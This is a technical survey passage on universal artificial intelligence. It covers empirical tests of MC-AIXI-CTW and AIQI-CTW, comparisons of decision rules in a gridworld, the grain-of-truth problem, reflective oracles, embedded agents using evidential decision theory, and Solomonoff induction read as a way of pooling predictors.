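Their version of Pacman has about 10^60 possible states, and the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. Eating a power pill makes the ghosts vulnerable, but the agent did not learn to chase them afterwards. Its score was still improving with more experience and more simulations. Each cycle takes 26 bits and the trees use only the previous 96 bits, so the agent's predictions were based on less than four cycles of history.

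### What the small worlds leave untested

In small worlds, researchers can often calculate the best policy and compare the agent with it. MC-AIXI-CTW's results show that averaging over hypotheses and planning ahead can produce near-optimal behaviour from experience alone, if the hypotheses suit the problem. They provide much less evidence about the universal prior, because trees that look back a fixed number of bits leave out most computable environments, including many with short programs. Veness and colleagues say that their agent could not cope with real images or sound.

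The experiments don't test AIXI's way of exploring either. MC-AIXI-CTW plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so it undervalues information that would be useful later, and its designers make it take random actions to compensate. In Tiger, it starts by acting at random 99% of the time, and still does so about 8% of the time after 25,000 cycles. It can recover from these random actions because opening the wrong door brings a penalty of 100 and the game then restarts. In an environment with an inescapable trap, the same schedule could leave the agent stuck permanently.

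Poor results would also be hard to interpret, because the agent's failure could come from the trees, the short horizon, too few simulations or AIXI's rule itself, and nobody can run the exact rule to find out which.

### Comparing decision rules in a gridworld

Aslanides and colleagues wrote open-source software in which agents with different decision rules can use the same hypotheses. The agents include one that applies AIXI's rule to a limited mixture of hypotheses, one that uses Thompson sampling to act on a hypothesis drawn at random, and one that uses the minimum description length (MDL) rule to act on the hypothesis that best balances simplicity and fit. Apart from the work on MC-AIXI-CTW, these were the only substantial experiments on AIXI at the time, and the first on its variants.

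The agents can step in four directions on a square grid or stand still, and they observe only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. Walking over an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. Some tiles are dispensers, which look like empty tiles but give a reward of 100 with a fixed probability θ in each cycle. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest θ and stay there.

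The three rules lead to different behavior in this design because a dispenser that gives no reward is easily mistaken for an empty tile. Suppose an agent thinks a tile is equally likely to be empty or to be a dispenser with θ = 0.75, and can tell them apart only by whether reward appears. After one cycle without reward, the probability of a dispenser falls to 20%, and after two it falls to about 6%. An agent that averages over the hypotheses can leave as soon as another tile looks more valuable. A Thompson sampling agent that has drawn the dispenser hypothesis stays until its commitment ends, even though its weights have changed. For an MDL agent, each cycle without reward is two bits of evidence against the dispenser. If the program for the dispenser hypothesis is ten bits shorter, the agent abandons that hypothesis only after more than five such cycles.

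These differences follow from the rules. Aslanides and colleagues present their experiments as qualitative illustrations of how the agents behave, and stress that the algorithms model rational behaviour and are not meant to be efficient. A ranking of the agents in this gridworld would depend on the hypotheses the programmers supplied and on how far ahead the agents could plan.

### Predicting returns instead of planning

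*A Model-Free Universal AI* tests AIQI-CTW, a computable version of AIQI, the agent that predicts the return of each action directly. AIQI-CTW makes these predictions with context tree weighting. It needs no tree search, so it chooses actions much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW. Kim and Lee compared the two agents on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, running each experiment with eight random seeds. When they plotted reward against computing time, AIQI-CTW had the advantage in all three.

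The comparison of speed is reasonably fair, since Kim and Lee adapted AIQI-CTW from the same code that they used for MC-AIXI-CTW. But to keep the running time manageable, they gave MC-AIXI-CTW far fewer resources than it had needed for near-optimal play:

| Problem | Cycles in the 2026 test | Cycles needed earlier | Simulations in the 2026 test | Simulations needed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
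| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 200 | 250 |
| 4×4 grid | 10,000 | 25,000 | 40 | 500 |

AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles, and the agents followed different exploration schedules. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW was still acting at random about 95% of the time near the end of its 5,000-cycle learning period, which kept its early rewards low. The results show that predicting returns directly can be the better use of limited computing time, but not that it leads to better decisions when computing time is plentiful. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

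These experiments also do not test AIQI's theoretical guarantee. The proof requires a gap between the end of each recorded return and the next entry, and AIQI-CTW omits this gap. AIQI-CTW also rounds returns to multiples of 1/9 or 1/13, far coarser than the 1/2,000 in the guaranteed settings given earlier.

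## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

The guarantees about AIXI's learning assume that AIXI's mixture gives the true environment positive weight. Game theorists call this assumption a *grain of truth*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced it in 1993 for players in a known, infinitely repeated game. They showed that if each player gives some weight to the policies the others actually follow, the players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone.

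AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment. But AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI agent may not be among the hypotheses.

### Two AIXI agents in one game

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher gets 1 if the sides are the same, and the other player gets 1 if they differ. Suppose two AIXI agents play this game forever. Both know the rules, care only about the current round and break ties in a fixed way. Each agent shows the side that is more likely to win according to its mixture, so it loses only when its opponent shows a side it had given a probability of at most 1/2. Each round has a loser, so at least one agent makes infinitely many wrong predictions. Against an opponent that follows a deterministic program of K bits, that agent could make at most K wrong predictions. Its opponent's moves therefore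 follow no program, and the true environment has no weight in that agent's mixture.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues describe the general problem. Environments that contain AIXI agents fall outside AIXI's hypothesis class, because a program can approximate AIXI's mixture from below but not its policy. AIXI may still predict correctly by luck. If the other agent happens to show heads every time, for example, some computable environment produces the same percepts.

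Adding the missing policy to the list of hypotheses does not solve the problem. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its list, its mixture changes, which may change its best policy. Agent 1 must then add this new policy, which may change agent 1's policy again. The list has to contain the best policies for agents that use that same list.

Some small lists of policies contain a best reply however a player weights the policies on them. One such list is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The list contains the policy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each t, and a version with no time limit. Two players who each choose best replies from this list end up either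 cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, to the list breaks this property. Against tit for tat, a player that has defected may do best to cooperate again right after the other player defects, and no policy on the list does that.

### Reflective oracles

A program can predict another program by running it, but if each runs the other, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced running the other program with a hypothetical device that any program can consult. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, where the program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle follows two rules:

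1. If the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
2. If the program outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always says yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random. No other frequency works. For example, if the oracle said yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 with a probability of 0.4, and the oracle would be required to always say no.

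The oracle also assigns the probability lost when programs run forever to the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. When asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. In the stricter version of the definition, the answer switches at a single point between them, say 0.4, which serves as the program's probability of outputting 1.

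Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use such an oracle to build a class of environments that contains its own best agents. They start with all programs that can consult the oracle, then use the oracle to complete the programs' probabilities. A program with the oracle can also calculate the weighted mixture of these environments, so the completed mixture belongs to the class.

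The agent's policy belongs to the class too. With the oracle, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but it cannot confirm that two actions are tied. Leike and colleagues therefore define a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of Left − value of Right + 1)/2, and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. If Left is worth 0.6 and Right 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers yes, so the agent presses Left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either button is optimal. Because this policy is a program that consults the oracle, another agent of the same kind can include it among its hypotheses.

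Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The program that approximates it builds a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, written as multiples of 2^(−k). It checks the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, then extends it to one more query and a finer scale. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier entry. Reflective oracles therefore cannot solve the halting problem.

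### What the repair assumes

All the agents must consult the same oracle, because many oracles satisfy the two rules and the proofs do not cover agents that use different ones. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about one another. This solves part of the coordination problem before the game begins. The agents must also let the oracle break their ties. Deterministic optimal policies exist, but they are typically outside the class. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the agent AIQI likewise needs random tie-breaking to have a grain of truth this way.

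With these assumptions, Bayesian agents that know which repeated game they are playing converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and his co-authors gave the full proof in 2025, because the 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and had not correctly solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They find it surprising that the agents learn to randomise, which equilibrium play in matching pennies requires but Bayesian decision theory does not.

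Agents that do not know the game can fail to learn the best responses to each other even if each has a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses include the true environment. Leike and colleagues give each player of matching pennies a dogmatic prior, so it believes that departing from a prescribed policy will probably end all its reward. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins 2/3 of the rounds and the other player wins 1/3, which is enough to keep both from trying anything else. If its opponent's play stayed the same, the matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and the other player could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

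Thompson sampling agents explore, and Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents sample from the reflective class, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1. This result covers only situations that arise in play, so the agents may still reply badly to moves that nobody makes.

### An agent that is part of its world

Even with a reflective oracle, the agent stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to rewrite the player's mind. A robot cannot safely assume that its environment will leave its decision-making unchanged. Suppose it can trade one of its own circuits for a reward of 1. Without the circuit it will always press Left, but only pressing Right earns further reward. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over all later actions,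 so it values the trade as if the robot would go on to press Right. AIXI can consider environments that ignore its later actions, but none in which it chooses badly, because its policy is not part of any environment.

The most direct remedy is to let each hypothesis generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's joint model does this, but it can fail even at a trivial task. The agent's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of the hypotheses correctly describes its own behaviour (the "grain of truth" problem). With no guarantee about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter analyse them as if an adversary had chosen them. Rescaling the probabilities helps in deterministic environments, but whether it helps when chance is involved is an open question.

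One compromise is to extract an environment from each joint hypothesis and then update that environment's weight only on percepts. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's, so the limits on prediction errors that follow from dominance also apply to it.

Meulemans and colleagues keep the joint model and repair its list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, written λ (lambda), which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's mixture over universes is ρ (rho). Taking an action a after a history h changes the weights even before the next percept arrives:

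weight of λ after taking a = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

The agent uses these new weights to predict percepts. It still takes the action with the highest expected reward, but its own choice now counts as evidence about the world.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose an agent is about to play a single round and considers four universes:

| Agent's move | Other player's move | Weight | Agent's reward |
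|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | 1 |

If the embedded agent cooperates, only the universes in which it cooperates remain. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.8, for an expected reward of 0.48. If the agent defects, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, so it cooperates. An agent that updates only on percepts, as AIXI does, assigns a 50% probability to the other player cooperating, whichever action it takes itself. It expects 0.30 from cooperating and 0.60 from defecting, so it defects.

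Philosophers call the embedded agent's way of reasoning *evidential decision theory* and AIXI's *causal decision theory*. A causal theorist objects that the agent's move has no effect on the other player's, so defecting always brings more reward. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it can lead to cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together, but neither reason settles the dispute.

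The universal prior gives considerable weight to universes that contain similar agents. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing a universe where another player has a particular unrelated policy of the same length takes about 1,000 more bits, but if the other player has the same policy, it may take only 10 more. The hypothesis that the other player is a copy then has a weight of around 2^(−10), or a thousandth, instead of 2^(−1,000). Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

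Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions approach the truth if the true universe has a grain of truth in ρ. This condition is unusual because the true universe includes the agent. Changing the prior may change how the agent acts, and therefore which universe is the true one. They meet the condition with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use.

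Embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent has stopped taking. An agent that always cooperates may go on believing that its partner would defect if it defected, although the partner would cooperate regardless. The longer the agent cooperates, the lower the probability of its defecting under ρ, and its forecast of what would follow a defection then depends on the few universes in which it defects.

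All these agents have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation of the version with reflective oracles. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead models the agent as a finite automaton inside a larger computation, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, so the agent is always smaller than its world. The agent's goal is *interactivity* rather than reward. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience, and an agent with this goal does worse if it ever stops learning. This model of a physical agent is more realistic, but it replaces AIXI's decision problem instead of solving it.

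### Predictors that need not be true

One can also give up the assumption that any hypothesis is true. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the mixture as a way to pool predictors, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. A predictor's loss in each cycle is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

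total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of ν + K(ν), for every predictor ν and every history.

This bound holds wherever the percepts come from. If a predictor with a complexity of 20 bits loses half a bit per cycle, the mixture loses at most 500,020 bits in a million cycles. The bound also covers the two AIXI agents playing matching pennies, so neither can predict much worse in total than a program that always gives each side a probability of 1/2.

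Bounds of this kind belong to the field of prediction with expert advice. *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* connects this field with how people pool their opinions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* applies the same reading to AIXI, citing Sterkenburg's dissertation, *Universal Prediction* (2018).

Sterkenburg doubts that the bound makes the mixture a universal method, as it would if the pool contained every possible method of prediction. If only computable methods count as possible, the mixture itself is not a possible method. Enlarging the pool to everything a program can approximate from below brings in the mixture's joint probabilities, but its predictions for the next symbol still cannot be approximated from below. Anyone who uses these predictions has to stop the approximation at some point, and a computable rule for stopping loses the universal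 guarantee. Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity matters here, since any positive weights give a similar bound.

### Acting on the pool

The argument for averaging treats a policy as a contract whose payoff depends on which environment is true. If none of the hypotheses is true, the contract never pays, and a hypothesis's weight is no longer the probability that it is true. We can rebuild part of the argument using contracts on percepts, which the agent observes. An agent that acts on the mixture then still avoids accepting a guaranteed loss. But so does an agent that acts on any other probability assignment, so we have to justify the mixture by how well it has predicted.

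A hypothesis that has predicted well can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent bets in each cycle on whether the next bit is 0 or 1, and 70% of the bits are 1. It has two predictors, one that always gives 1 a probability of 0.99 and another that always gives it 0.4. Betting on the first predictor's forecasts wins 70% of the time, and betting on the second's wins 30%. But the first has an average log loss of about 2.0 bits per cycle, because it gives 0 a probability of only 0.01, while the second averages about 1.15. The weight therefore shifts to the second predictor, and the agent ends up winning only 30% of its bets.

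AIXI's much larger pool also contains a predictor that assigns probability 0.7 to 1, which would soon outweigh both. Even so, the bound on total loss only weakly limits how many bets the agent can lose. That predictor loses 0.88 bits per cycle, and each wrong bet adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss. If the bits come from a source outside the class, the bound by itself allows the agent to lose up to 88% of its bets.

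The record also covers only the actions the agent has taken. If two predictors disagree only about an action it never tries, their relative weight stays where the prior set it. When some hypothesis is true, that weight can at least express a degree of belief in it. On the pooling reading, the weight is only a starting value for comparing the predictors' accuracy, and the agent never collects the data to make that comparison.

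The bound on unlikely hypotheses still holds, because it follows from the arithmetic of the mixture and does not require any hypothesis to be true. But the margin now measures only how strongly the mixture favours an action, not how much reward the agent should expect. The proof that AIXI's estimate of its own value approaches the true value requires the true environment to be in the class.

One response is to use a set of probability distributions and judge each policy by its worst case across the set. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that some researchers recommend such sets for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. But the distributions in the set it derives from AIXI's mixture differ only in how they assign the probability that the predictors leave unassigned. If the predictors are wrong about the rest, every distribution in the set has the same error.
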